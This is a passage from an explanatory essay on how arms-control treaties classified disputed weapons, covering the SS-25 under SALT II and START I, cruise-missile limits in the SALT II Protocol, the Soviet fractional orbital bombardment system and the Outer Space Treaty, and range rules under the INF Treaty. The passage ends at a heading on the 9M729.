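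Soviet encryption rose sharply around 1981, to between 30 and 98 percent of the telemetry, depending on the report, and American officials said it was heaviest on the SS-25. Earle suspected that Moscow increased encryption once Washington made clear it would not ratify the treaty. Soviet officials reportedly offered to discuss the matter if the Americans would name the channels they needed. The Americans replied that Moscow already knew. The FAS Public Interest Report argued that this was a mistake, because naming channels Moscow had already blocked would reveal little. That seems right, although a full list would also have shown Soviet engineers how American analysts did their calculations.

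Encryption therefore interfered most with the measurement in dispute. American ships near the missile's impact area were also out of action for at least one test. So early in the dispute, the United States had an incomplete figure for the old missile and an uncertain figure for the new one.

### The charge about the warhead's weight

Washington accused Moscow of breaking another rule with the same missile. Many missiles carry a "bus", which steers and releases the reentry vehicles after the main engines stop. Engineers might be able to quickly add warheads to a missile that has a bus and a light single warhead, so SALT II required the reentry vehicle on any single-warhead missile with a bus to weigh at least half of the missile's throw-weight. American intelligence reportedly estimated that the SS-25's reentry vehicle weighed 40 to 50 percent of its throw-weight.

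The treaty applied the half-weight rule only to types that had flown by 1 May 1979. If the SS-25 was a new type, the rule did not cover it, but it was an illegal second new type. If it was a modernised SS-13, the rule did cover it. The two American charges could not both be true, but Moscow could not rebut one without exposing itself to the other.

Soviet officials answered that the real reentry vehicle weighed more than half the missile's throw-weight, and implied that the test flights had carried a lighter instrument package instead. This defence made their other one harder to sustain. Suppose the tests showed a throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms with a reentry vehicle of 450. The bus and other equipment would account for the remaining 550 kilograms, so a reentry vehicle that met the rule would have to weigh at least 550. That would raise the missile's throw-weight to at least 1,100 kilograms,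 and the SS-13's would have to be at least 1,048 for the SS-25 to count as a modification of it.

The treaty set a more flexible minimum for single-warhead missiles without a bus, such as the SS-13. Moscow could have argued that the SS-25, as a modernised SS-13, qualified for this easier rule, but it chose not to. The argument would have been hard to make because the SS-25 plainly had a bus.

The FAS Public Interest Report considered the risk small because a reentry vehicle in the 40 to 50 percent range left too little weight for even one more. FAS's later technical page suggests that judgment was too relaxed. It reports that Soviet engineers flew the SS-25 at least once with four warheads, and perhaps in 1991 with two, but took the idea no further.

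### What START I changed

SALT II banned nearly all new types of missile, so a government gained by calling its missile an existing type. START I allowed new types, but it fixed the number of warheads counted for each existing type and barred any increase. This gave a government that wanted more warheads on a missile a reason to call it new.

The negotiators responded by making it harder for a missile to count as new. According to the US government's commentary on the definitions, which FAS hosts, a country should have to do significant engineering work and flight-testing before a missile counts as new. The definition is in the US State Department's *Definitions Annex*.

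| Feature | New under SALT II if it differed by | New under START I if it differed by |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stages | any change | any change |
| Propellant type, any stage | any change | any change |
| Launch-weight | more than 5% | 10% or more |
| Length | more than 5% | 10% or more (first stage, or missile without its front section) |
| Diameter | more than 5% (largest diameter) | 5% or more (first stage) |
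| Throw-weight | more than 5% | an increase of 21% or more, with a change of 5% or more in first-stage length |

The annex also requires a new missile to differ from "each type declared previously", though it can differ from one type in its stages and from another in its diameter. A country therefore could not have a missile classed as new by comparing it only with an earlier type that suited its case.

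A change in throw-weight alone no longer made a missile a new type. The US State Department's *Protocol on ICBM and SLBM Throw-weight* prohibits increases of more than 21 percent over the initial figure for existing types. A country that wanted a larger increase had to alter the missile enough to make it a new type. If throw-weight was the only reason for calling it new, the first stage also had to change in length by at least five percent, which inspectors could measure directly.

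They could do so because START I required both sides to show their missiles. At exhibitions before the treaty took effect, each side could check the dimensions the other had declared. For a new type or variant, the US State Department's *Annex 11 to the Inspection Protocol* calls for displaying the first stage separately and the assembled missile outside its canister. If a country declared a missile new because of its launch weight, the other side could have the old and new missiles weighed.

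The parties also settled the baseline in advance. FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, another US government commentary, explains that they treated the initial throw-weights of existing missiles as "agreed". Most of the data they exchanged remained open to challenge. Later Russian data, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, list the SS-13 and the SS-25 on separate lines.

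The protocol sets out how to determine the throw-weight of new missiles. A missile's throw-weight is the greatest it has demonstrated in flight tests. For a new ICBM, the figure cannot be lower than the weight it could carry 11,000 kilometres, so a government cannot get a low figure just by testing with light loads. The developer calculates this minimum using agreed assumptions, such as full fuel tanks and a spherical, non-rotating Earth.

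FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Throw-weight Protocol*, also a US government text, describes the tricks the negotiators wanted to prevent. Engineers could load a missile with dead weight, drop it just before the engine stopped, and learn how the missile handled a heavier load without the extra weight being counted. The protocol therefore counts nearly everything that separates once the missile is within 1,000 metres per second of its final speed. The first seven flights of a new missile normally do not count, partly because early Soviet tests carried extra instruments, but they do if one of them carried much more than the later flights did.

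START I also banned encrypting telemetry in ICBM and submarine-launched missile tests, with limited exceptions. The treaty banned jamming telemetry and recording the data on board for later recovery instead of broadcasting it. A US Department of Defense list of implementing agreements includes arrangements for handing over telemetry tapes and playback equipment, whereas the two governments had earlier refused to name a channel.

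Even so, the protocol produced a classification dispute before anyone had signed it. Most missiles with several warheads use a separate device to release them. American negotiators believed that the final stage of the Soviet SS-N-23, a submarine-launched missile, released the warheads itself, and they had written a rule that counted the weight of such a stage as throw-weight. Late in the talks, the Soviet side declared that the SS-N-23 was not that kind of missile. Two days before the signing in July 1991, the Americans accepted the Soviet figure for its throw-weight but reserved the right to contest the figure for any later missile with a similar design.

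### Missiles at the edge of the new rules

The Topol-M, a successor to the SS-25, was just under the 21 percent limit. *Bulava has six warheads* (2006), a note on newly released treaty data, gives its throw-weight as 1,200 kilograms, 20 percent above the SS-25's 1,000. Russia listed the missile under START I as the "RS-12M Variant 2", and RS-12M is the SS-25's treaty name. The treaty uses "variant" for a missile that belongs to an existing type but that inspectors can tell apart from others of that type. The name therefore suggests a modification, though a name alone does not settle a missile's legal status.

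An increase of 21 percent would have brought an SS-25 to 1,210 kilograms. The protocol rounds throw-weights to the nearest 50 kilograms, so 1,200 was the highest figure Russia could declare for a missile of the same type. Its designers may well have worked to that limit. Under SALT II's five percent rule, a missile declared at 1,200 kilograms would have been far too heavy to count as a modified SS-25. The rounding would also have been far too coarse for that rule, because one 50-kilogram step is five percent of 1,000.

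The question came up again after START I expired, when Russia tested a missile called Rubezh. In Washington, opponents of further nuclear reductions called it a new missile that violated arms control agreements. FAS's *Russian Missile Test Creates Confusion and Opposition in Washington* found that the public evidence pointed to a modified RS-24 Yars, an existing Russian ICBM. FAS conceded that many facts were missing, including exactly what the missile was.

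## Launch platform and postponement: cruise missiles in SALT II

The Soviet Union withheld figures that might have settled the SS-25 dispute, but figures mattered much less in the argument over cruise missiles. Both governments knew roughly what the new American missile could do, but from early 1975 until May 1979 they could not agree on how to count it. Most SALT categories were defined by launcher, and this missile could be launched from many kinds of platform. The negotiators eventually agreed on a rule for missiles launched from aircraft, but postponed the question of those launched from ships, submarines and trucks.

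### One missile, many launchers

The Pentagon proposed a long-range cruise missile in June 1972, within a month of SALT I. By the time Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II, the United States was developing versions for aircraft, for submarines and ships (the Tomahawk), and for trucks. Huisken (1980), in *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control*, reports that all three shared an engine and guidance system, and that one of the two designs competing for the air-launched contract was a variant of the Tomahawk. The Tomahawk was 21 inches across to fit a torpedo tube, and it had flown more than 2,000 miles (3,200 kilometres) in tests.

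Counting launchers works for ICBMs because a silo is easy to see and has only one use. But a torpedo tube that launches cruise missiles also fires torpedoes, and nobody outside the submarine can tell what is in it. The US Navy planned to put two or three nuclear cruise missiles on each attack submarine. With 72 of these submarines in service and 28 more planned or under construction, that meant 200 to 300 missiles. But each submarine could carry more than 20, and Soviet planners could never rule out that many submarines had full loads. Counting every submarine as full would have given a total of at least 2,000.

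Range was little help in classifying the missile either, because the targets it could reach depended on where it was launched. It could reach the Soviet Union from a truck in West Germany or a submarine offshore, but not from a truck in Nevada. In 1976 American officials moved the sea-launched version from the strategic category to the "theatre" category, for weapons meant for a regional war, without shortening its range. Soviet negotiators kept demanding that it count toward the treaty's limits.

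In January 1976, Kissinger and Brezhnev tried to set a separate range limit for each kind of launcher. Kissinger's cable home, *Message From Secretary of State Kissinger to the President's Assistant*, shows how far they got in one evening.

| Launcher | Longest range under discussion, January 1976 | Longest range allowed under the 1979 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bomber | 2,500 km (agreed) | No limit, but the bomber counts toward a lower ceiling |
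| Other aircraft | 600 km (agreed) | 600 km |
| Submarine | Apparently 600 km (agreed) | 600 km until the end of 1981 |
| Surface ship | 2,500 km (US) or 600 km (Soviet) | 600 km until the end of 1981 |
| Land | Unsettled: 600 km, 2,500 km or just short of intercontinental | 600 km until the end of 1981 |

Huisken doubted that anyone could have verified limits of this sort, because all the versions might have looked identical even under close examination.

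### Where the 600-kilometre line came from

The line dates from the Vladivostok summit of November 1974, where Ford and Brezhnev agreed to count long-range missiles carried by bombers. Kissinger said in a briefing afterwards that "airborne missiles" with a range above 600 kilometres would each count toward the ceiling. The Soviets took this to include cruise missiles, while the Americans said it meant only ballistic ones.

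Huisken thinks the Soviet reading was justified. The leaders had discussed air-launched cruise missiles at Vladivostok, and the United States was developing no other long-range missile for its bombers. The best evidence for the American reading is that Washington had first offered to limit bomber-launched missiles in return for limits on heavy Soviet ICBMs, and the summit produced no new limits on those ICBMs. The Ford Library's *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions*, a list of proposed edits from the Ford years, would have settled the matter in Washington's favour by adding the word "ballistic", so that the text limited "air-to-surface ballistic missiles, not air-to-surface missiles".

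In September 1975 the United States proposed raising the range threshold to between 1,500 and 2,000 kilometres. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal, and the threshold stayed at 600 kilometres.

### The limits on air-launched missiles

The SALT II treaty limited air-launched cruise missiles until the end of 1985, through the aircraft that carried them. The Protocol, a short-term agreement attached to the treaty, covered only sea- and ground-launched cruise missiles. A common mistake in summaries of SALT II is to place all cruise missiles under the Protocol. This is an easy mistake to make from the official American account that FAS hosts, which lists "cruise missile constraints" among the Protocol's subjects.

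Under the text in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, all bombers equipped for cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres counted as heavy bombers. They also came under a lower ceiling of 1,320, which they shared with launchers of missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads. Those launchers could not exceed 1,200, so each side could have 120 cruise missile bombers without giving up any permitted launchers. Each further bomber took a place that a launcher could have filled. The United States could add bombers without immediately giving up existing launchers. On the day of signature it declared 1,046 such launchers and three bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles, which left it 271 places.

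The treaty also limited how many missiles the bombers could carry. The Soviet side wanted to count a bomber once for every 20 missiles aboard, so an aircraft with 60 would have counted three times. The Americans wanted to use 35 instead of 20 and to average the load across the fleet. The two sides settled on an average of 28 missiles per bomber. Agreed statements in the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* limited existing types, such as the B-52, to 20 each and counted every bomber as carrying the largest load for which any bomber of its type was equipped.

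Because the limit of 28 missiles per bomber was an average, it left room for much bigger aircraft. A side with 120 bombers could deploy 120 × 28 = 3,360 missiles, for example by putting 20 on each of 96 B-52s (1,920) and 60 on each of 24 converted transport aircraft (1,440).

### How to measure the range

American cruise missiles compared the ground below them with stored maps, so planners could route them around mountains and air defences. While the two sides were still discussing a 2,500-kilometre limit for air-launched missiles, American officials wanted to measure the range in a straight line from launch point to target. To allow for detours, the Defense Department reportedly wanted the missile to be able to fly 3,750 kilometres, and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency thought 3,250 was enough. An American position paper published by the State Department's Office of the Historian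 proposed "maximum system operational range" as the measure.

The negotiators chose a stricter definition, under which a cruise missile's range is the greatest distance it can cover "in its standard design mode flying until fuel exhaustion", measured along its path over the Earth's surface. Detours therefore count, and so does range that the operators never use, as it does under the MTCR's definition. The definition left some room for argument, because the agreed statements do not explain "standard design mode" and altitude affects a cruise missile's range much as it did the Backfire's.

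In the end the definition mattered only for the 600-kilometre threshold, because Moscow gave up its limit on the range of air-launched missiles in September 1978. Gromyko reportedly said, "You can fly your cruise missile around the world if you like."

### Nuclear or conventional

The United States began by arguing that only nuclear-armed cruise missiles should count. The same American position paper allows for conceding this point in return for Soviet movement on verification. But the Pentagon was also interested in conventional versions. James Schlesinger, Secretary of Defense until November 1975, resisted concessions on cruise missiles partly because he expected the missiles to have a major conventional role.

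Gromyko insisted in December 1978 that every armed cruise missile count, because nobody could tell from outside which warhead a missile carried. American officials had by then reached a similar conclusion, because exempting conventional missiles would have let the Soviet Union arm its Backfires with nuclear missiles disguised as conventional ones. The risk was plausible because American intelligence had detected a Soviet cruise missile fly about 750 miles (1,200 kilometres) after launch from a Backfire.

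In its February 1979 message to Moscow, the State Department accepted that conventional and nuclear missiles would count alike on aircraft, as the two sides had already agreed for missiles launched from land and sea. It added that this was "without prejudice" to later agreements. The concession affected real plans. The US Navy wanted a conventional anti-ship missile with a range of 400 nautical miles, or about 740 kilometres, which was over the line. (The negotiators wrote separate rules for unarmed drones that resemble cruise missiles.)

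### The Protocol

The Protocol banned the deployment of cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres on sea-based or land-based launchers. It also banned using those launchers to flight-test long-range cruise missiles with several independently aimed warheads. It still allowed tests of single-warhead missiles, the kind the United States was building, to any range. The Protocol was to expire on 31 December 1981.

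American negotiators tried to keep the temporary limit from becoming a precedent. Vance (1978), in *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State*, reported Gromyko's confirmation that the limits on sea- and ground-launched missiles would end with the Protocol. Vance wanted the treaty to define cruise missiles as air-launched weapons, so that nobody could later argue that a general definition covered the others. The treaty and the Protocol therefore have nearly identical definitions, but the treaty's covers missiles tested from or deployed on aircraft, while the Protocol's covers those tested from or deployed on sea- or land-based launchers. The treaty goes beyond air-launched missiles only in banning cruise missile launchers on the seabed.

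In February 1976 Ford's government proposed leaving cruise missiles and the Backfire bomber to the next round of talks, and Carter's government offered the same in March 1977 as its second choice. The missile's first sponsors had no settled use for it beyond bargaining, but by 1975 the armed services and European allies were finding uses, and each new one made a limit harder to accept. Some early supporters had counted on limits being too hard to verify, which would keep the missile out of SALT permanently.

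Moscow refused both times, since postponement without a limit would have left the United States free to deploy. Soviet officials also worried about the cost of defending against air-launched cruise missiles, and American officials estimated that a respectable defence would cost about $60 billion. Huisken believes that Moscow was increasingly concerned that West Germany might build its own conventional version with American help and later obtain a nuclear warhead for it. The Soviet delegation therefore wanted the limits on sea- and ground-launched missiles in the treaty, where they would have lasted until 1985.

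The Protocol was a compromise between these positions. The Soviet Union got an immediate limit, which it openly expected to see extended, while the United States got an expiry date and freedom to test. American officials defended the Protocol by saying that the United States could not break the limit even if it wanted to, presumably because neither missile would be ready before the limit expired.

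### What happened after 1981

Neither country ratified SALT II, so the Protocol was never legally in force before its expiry date passed, and it does not seem to have delayed anything. On 12 December 1979, less than six months after the signing in Vienna, NATO ministers approved deploying 464 American ground-launched cruise missiles in Europe, starting in 1983. The first arrived that year, and the missiles stayed until the INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated their class.

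Sea-launched missiles came up again in the START talks. The Soviet Union spent most of the talks trying to bring the nuclear ones into the treaty, according to the US government commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty*. The United States refused, arguing that they were not strategic weapons and that nobody could verify a limit on them. In July 1991 the two sides instead exchanged declarations that were politically but not legally binding. Each side would announce every year how many nuclear sea-launched missiles with a range above 600 kilometres it planned to deploy in each of the next five years, and would keep that number at or below 880.

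The limit of 880 was very loose. It was higher than any existing or planned American stock and applied only to missiles aboard ships and submarines, so each side could keep any number ashore. Two months later President George Bush announced that he would remove all nuclear Tomahawks from American ships and submarines, and on 4 October Mikhail Gorbachev announced a similar Soviet withdrawal. The commentary therefore predicted that both sides' yearly declarations would fall to zero. The two leaders' announcements did far more than the declarations to take nuclear cruise missiles off ships.

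The Protocol did have one lasting effect, on the range threshold used in START. The United States wanted the START declarations to cover shorter-range missiles too, because they could threaten American coastal targets. Soviet negotiators cited the Protocol as a precedent for 600 kilometres, and the public declarations kept that threshold. The two sides agreed to exchange figures confidentially for missiles with ranges between 300 and 600 kilometres, a band in which only the Soviet Union had nuclear missiles. Vance's drafting had ruled out a legal claim that the old definition still applied, but Soviet negotiators could still use the old number in bargaining. The earlier rule on warheads did not carry over, and the 1991 declarations left out conventional missiles.

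### Postponing a category

Negotiators postpone deciding how to treat a category of weapons in the long term so that they can finish the rest of an agreement. Until later talks settle the question, they may leave the weapons unrestricted, as Ford proposed, or restrict them for a fixed period, as the Protocol did.

The best argument for the Protocol is that it saved the rest of SALT II. Cruise missiles and the Backfire had blocked the talks for more than two years when the two sides agreed in May 1977 to combine a treaty, a temporary protocol and a statement of principles for the next round. Within another two years they finished the ceilings, the limits on warheads per missile and the rule on new types. The political promise to observe these terms lasted until 1986. But critics in the United States complained that the Protocol restricted American cruise missiles and not the Backfire or the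 SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile aimed mainly at Europe.

The best argument against postponement is that development of the missiles continued in the meantime, which made them harder to give up each year. In early 1976, when a ban on long-range sea-launched missiles was reportedly close to agreement, the United States had not begun developing the ground-launched version. By the end of 1979 NATO had committed to deploying that version, and by 1991 nuclear Tomahawks were at sea. But it is unclear whether a ban could have been reached without postponement, because the Pentagon had strongly opposed the 1976 package when Kissinger brought it home.

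The Protocol handled another unresolved weapon, the mobile ICBM, more carefully. It banned flight tests from mobile launchers as well as deployment. Under an agreed statement, mobile launchers would count toward the treaty's ceilings after the Protocol expired unless the parties agreed to ban them, so neither side could escape a limit by waiting. For sea- and ground-launched cruise missiles, testing continued and no limit would apply after expiry, so delay favoured the United States, which claimed a ten-year lead in the technology. The only safeguard was a promise in the statement of principles to pursue a resolution in the next talks. However, a fallback like the one for mobile ICBMs would have been harder to write for cruise missiles, because the negotiators had no reliable way to count the ones on ships and submarines.

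## What counts as placing a weapon in orbit: the Soviet fractional orbital system

In the 1960s Soviet engineers developed the fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS), which was hard to classify because of its flight path rather than, as with cruise missiles, the many platforms that could launch it. A FOBS sends a nuclear warhead into a low path around the Earth, then brakes it so that it falls on its target before completing one circuit. The Outer Space Treaty bans states from placing nuclear weapons in orbit, so governments had to decide whether a FOBS did that.

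### How the weapon flies

An ICBM's warhead coasts to its target along a high arc. A FOBS rocket instead brings its payload to orbital speed, about 7.8 kilometres per second at its altitude. The payload would then keep circling the Earth, so the weapon needs a braking rocket to bring it down. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The FOBS of War* describes a one-minute braking burn, after which the warhead separated and fell to its target.

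US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara publicly compared the two weapons on 3 November 1967. The figures below come mainly from *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara* (McNamara, 1967).

| | Soviet ICBM | Soviet FOBS |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest height | About 1,300 km | About 160 km |
| Direction of approach to the US | From the north | From the north or the south |
| When defenders can tell where it will land | Once its engines stop | About 3 minutes and 800 km before impact |
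| Flight time | About 30 minutes | Up to 10 minutes shorter |
| Warning from US radars in the north | About 15 minutes | Possibly none |

The low path gives less warning because radar cannot see over the horizon. Based on geometry alone, an object 1,300 kilometres up comes into a ground radar's view about 3,800 kilometres away, while one at 160 kilometres comes into view about 1,400 kilometres away, a distance it covers in roughly three minutes. An attack from the south would avoid the northern radars.

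The weapon sacrificed accuracy and payload to shorten the warning time. McNamara estimated its warhead at one to three megatons, a fraction of what the same rocket could deliver as an ICBM, and thought the weapon too inaccurate to destroy missiles in silos. The likely targets were about 40 American bomber bases, where crews needed the warning time to take off. But the United States was already deploying new radars that could detect launches beyond the horizon, and McNamara expected them to restore about 15 minutes of warning. According to the White House memoranda in *Military Significance of Soviet FOBS* (1967), infrared satellites would also report Soviet launches in real time from mid-1970.

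### What the tests were for

American officials first had to work out what they were watching. Time's *The Space Bomb* counted eleven Soviet launches since 17 September 1966 in which the payload was meant to come down within one orbit. An internal memorandum dated 17 October 1967, in the same archive file as McNamara's transcript, gives the orbit as 135 to 213 kilometres high, with a period of 87.8 minutes. The rockets flew east from Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan, and the payloads landed at Kapustin Yar, just short of a full orbit.

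The memorandum gave practice for bringing spacecraft back from the Moon as the most likely purpose. The rocket as tested seemed too weak to carry a weapon north or south toward America, because it would lose the boost that the Earth's rotation gives an eastward launch. But signals from the last part of the flight resembled those from ordinary warhead tests. Two weeks later McNamara judged a weapon more likely than a space programme but was still uncertain. Soviet forces settled the question in 1968 by deploying the weapon.

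### The words of Article IV

In Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty, states agree "not to place in orbit around the earth any objects carrying nuclear weapons" or other weapons of mass destruction. They also agree to keep these weapons off the Moon and other celestial bodies, and not to station them in space "in any other manner". The treaty does not define "orbit" or "place".

Diplomats took this language almost unchanged from a United Nations resolution of October 1963. American officials preparing the resolution had argued over whether to say "nuclear weapons" or "weapons of mass destruction", which the Joint Chiefs of Staff preferred. The officials considered whether the broader term might allow small nuclear weapons in orbit for use against satellites or missiles, but the Chiefs' representative conceded that the United States could not defend that reading. The Chiefs also considered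 inspection of American spacecraft before launch unacceptable. The 1967 treaty gave nobody the right to inspect a rocket on its launch pad, which made it hard to establish whether an object was "carrying" a nuclear weapon.

### Does "place in orbit" require a full revolution?

McNamara told reporters that the Soviet Union had agreed not to put warheads into "full orbit", so a fractional orbit was not a violation. Edward Welsh, executive secretary of the National Aeronautics and Space Council, objected the next day in a memorandum to Walt Rostow, the national security adviser. Welsh pointed out that Article IV does not contain the phrase "full orbit". In his view, a spacecraft is in orbit as soon as it has the height and speed to circle the Earth, even if it is brought down early.

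Welsh was right about the physics. The path of the Soviet test vehicles was 135 kilometres above the ground at its lowest point, while an ICBM's path, if extended, would pass through the Earth.

Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security Council staff answered Welsh that the treaty's drafters had wanted to stop states from keeping nuclear weapons overhead in peacetime as a threat, and had deliberately left out missiles that merely pass through space. Keeny therefore saw the FOBS as an extension of the ICBM problem. The treaty's text somewhat supports this reading, because the words "in any other manner" imply that placing a weapon in orbit is one way of stationing it, and a warhead that spends less than 90 minutes in space on its way to a target is hardly stationed there. Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the United Nations, had also told senators in 1967 that the ban on placing objects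 in orbit "means satellites".

But Keeny also thought McNamara had created a problem by drawing such a sharp line at one revolution. The Soviet system could clearly circle the Earth several times, and McNamara had said that doing so would break the agreement. This implied that even an unarmed flight of several orbits might be a violation, which Keeny did not believe. He advised officials to play the point down until they knew how they would respond to such a flight. Under McNamara's test, the same missile and warhead could also be lawful or unlawful depending on when the braking rocket fired.

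### Tests without a warhead, and missiles in silos

Welsh and Keeny agreed that a test without a nuclear warhead did not violate Article IV, because the article covers only objects "carrying" such weapons. Keeny considered this the fundamental reason to conclude that the Soviet Union had not violated the treaty. That conclusion relied partly on a lack of evidence, because American officials had seen no sign of a warhead but could not inspect the payloads.

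The State Department said in a cable of 10 November to all American diplomatic posts that even a test with a live warhead would be lawful, because the warhead would not complete an orbit. Such a test would be a violation on Welsh's reading. The department did not expect the Soviet Union to try one.

A missile in a silo raised less difficulty, because Article IV restricts what states put in space and the cable confirmed that states could develop space weapons and deploy them on the ground. So even if Welsh was right, the Soviet Union could build the system, test it with dummy warheads and keep armed missiles ready for launch. It would break the treaty only by flying a live warhead, which in practice meant a reckless test or a nuclear attack. The dispute over "full orbit" therefore mattered much less to Soviet planners than to lawyers.

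### Why Washington took the narrow view

McNamara's position was unpopular. According to a *Guardian* report in the same file, Senator Henry Jackson, who later fought to count the Backfire, thought the Soviet Union had broken at least the spirit of the agreement. A West German foreign ministry official asked why the Americans had chosen to announce that the treaty was intact. *The Orbital Bombing System*, a 1967 critique, focused more on defence, arguing that McNamara's planned missile shield against China faced only one direction and that the United States needed one covering all 360 degrees.

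The narrow reading also left the United States free to deploy its own FOBS, as the State Department noted in its cable. The Space Review's *FOBS, MOBS, and the reality of the Article IV nuclear weapons prohibition* describes two American programmes that benefited from the same reasoning: a nuclear-armed rocket for destroying satellites, and the planned missile shield, whose long-range interceptors would have exploded nuclear warheads about 560 kilometres up. Both would have carried nuclear weapons into space only in wartime.

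The essay nevertheless credits the Johnson administration mainly with refusing to bend a new treaty for short-term advantage. A statement warning that vague charges would degrade the treaty provides some evidence for this. The essay attributes the statement to McNamara, but the file shows that Keeny drafted it for possible use in the Senate. The essay also extends the American position to weapons that make several orbits before attacking, on the ground that a state would launch them only as an act of war. That goes too far, because McNamara had called such a flight a violation, and a warhead that has circled the Earth several times is hard to tell from one stationed in orbit.

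### Naming the weapon in the ban

The Soviet Union based its fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS) on the SS-9, a large ICBM, and deployed 18 launchers, all at the Tyuratam test range. American negotiators dealt with these launchers in SALT II. Article IX of the treaty, in the text published by the American Presidency Project, bans each side from developing, testing or deploying systems for placing nuclear weapons into Earth orbit, "including fractional orbital missiles".

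This made all three questions about Article IV irrelevant between the two countries. The ban covered the missile itself, so it applied even if the missile was in a silo or carried a dummy warhead, and regardless of how many revolutions it made. An attached understanding required the Soviet Union to destroy twelve of the existing launchers within eight months of the treaty's entry into force and allowed it to convert the other six to test modernised missiles. The Soviet Union also had to destroy the fractional orbital missiles.

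The word "including" was slightly awkward for Washington because it made a fractional orbital missile one kind of system for placing weapons in orbit, which was closer to Welsh's view than to McNamara's. The Space Review essay argues that the negotiators were making an arms control bargain, not reinterpreting the older treaty. That is plausible, since a state can agree to give up something that had been lawful.

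SALT II never entered into force, but the Soviet Union dismantled the launchers in 1982 and 1983. According to the essay, Moscow had probably kept them mainly as a bargaining chip and scrapped them because they were obsolete. The new American warning systems had certainly removed much of the weapon's original advantage.

START I kept the ban and improved the wording. Each party agreed not to produce, test or deploy systems for placing nuclear weapons "into Earth orbit or a fraction of an Earth orbit". The treaty named fractional orbits separately, so nobody had to decide whether they counted as orbits. The explicit ban ended when START I expired in December 2009, because New START did not repeat it. New START allowed both sides to modernise their forces within its overall limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

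### The Chinese test of 2021

On 27 July 2021 China launched a rocket carrying a hypersonic glide vehicle, an unpowered craft that manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. According to the Pentagon's 2022 report on Chinese military power, this was China's first fractional orbital launch of an ICBM with such a vehicle, and the flight covered about 40,000 kilometres in more than 100 minutes. China's foreign ministry said China had tested a reusable spacecraft, so the first disagreement, as in 1967, was about what the object was.

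The Soviet warhead fell along a predictable path once its braking rocket had fired. A glide vehicle can still turn on the way down, which makes its target harder to predict. In September 2022 the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon, held a classified meeting on Chinese and Russian work on fractional orbital weapons. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in 2025 that China could have 60 such weapons by 2035 and Russia 12.

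The explicit bans in SALT II and START I never applied to China, because both treaties were agreements between Washington and Moscow. Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty does apply, because China has belonged to that treaty since 1983. Nobody has shown that the 2021 vehicle carried a nuclear weapon, so neither Welsh's reading nor Keeny's would treat the flight as a violation. McNamara's test would have been awkward to apply, because the flight's 40,000 kilometres almost exactly match the Earth's circumference. Lawyers would have had to decide whether the final glide counted as part of the orbit.

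American governments have not tried to revive Welsh's interpretation against Russia either. Another essay in The Space Review notes that the State Department accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty but did not allege that its new weapons breached Article IV. The essay suggests the 1967 precedent may be part of the reason.

Under the interpretation the US government adopted in 1967, China, Russia and the United States may all build fractional orbital missiles and keep them armed in silos, but Article IV still forbids them from putting a nuclear weapon into orbit and leaving it there.

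## Range: disputes under the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty defined its category mainly by distance, which looked easier to apply than an undefined word like "orbit", but disputes arose over both the lower and upper limits. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, but not missiles launched from ships or aircraft. To comply, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846. When the United States left the treaty in 2019, a key reason it gave was that one Russian cruise missile could fly more than 500 kilometres.

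### How the treaty measured range

The INF Treaty (Reagan Library, 1987) has separate range tests for ballistic and cruise missiles. A ballistic missile's range is "the maximum range to which it has been tested". A cruise missile's range is the distance it could fly in its standard design mode before running out of fuel, the same test as in SALT II.

The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019), a background paper for members of Congress, shows why a single method of determining range would not have suited both ballistic and cruise missiles. A ballistic missile follows a predictable arc, so its range is fairly easy to measure from a flight test. A cruise missile can change direction, and its range varies with altitude, so one flight reveals little about its maximum range. Analysts also need to estimate the missile's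 weight and fuel capacity.

The difference matters when a government never flies a missile to its full range. Suppose a missile could reach 600 kilometres but has flown only 480. The treaty allows it if it is ballistic and bans it if it is a cruise missile. The ballistic missile rule relies on flights that other countries can track, but it lets a government keep a missile legal by not testing it to its full range. The cruise missile rule closes that loophole but relies on a figure that only the designers know for certain.

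Under the treaty's type rules, one example could also determine the status of all the others. If one missile of a type was in the banned range, every missile of that type counted as being in it. If a launcher had contained or launched a banned missile, every launcher of that type counted as a launcher for that missile.

Article VII contains an exception that later proved important. Engineers often test naval missiles on land because it is cheaper and makes data easier to collect. The article therefore excludes a cruise missile launched from land at a test site, if the launcher is fixed, used only for tests, and looks different from launchers of ground-based missiles. The missile must also not be one "to be used in a ground-based mode". Satellites can help check the site and the launcher, but the last condition depends on the owner's plans. A 2,000-kilometre flight from a fixed launcher can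 therefore look lawful for years, until the same missile is seen on a truck.

### The SS-23: a missile banned by name

The SS-23, or Oka, a mobile ballistic missile with a range near the treaty's lower limit, was already in service when the negotiators met. The Soviet Union had deployed it in the early 1980s. The Soviet military put its range at about 400 kilometres, which would have left it outside the treaty, but American officials thought it could reach 500.

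The negotiators settled the matter by listing the SS-23 in Article III, under the Soviet name OTR-23, among the existing shorter-range missiles. The range tests apply only to missiles that Article III does not list, so the SS-23 was banned regardless of how far it had flown. Neither side had to concede anything about its range, and later measurements could not change its status. The Soviet Union had 18 months to destroy its stock.

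Listing works only for weapons that both sides know about at signature, and designers of later missiles aimed for ranges just under the treaty's 500-kilometre threshold. Russia gives the range of the 9M728, a cruise missile in its Iskander system, as 490 kilometres. The US Army's Precision Strike Missile was originally designed for a maximum range of 499 kilometres, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*.

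### The American case against the 9M729

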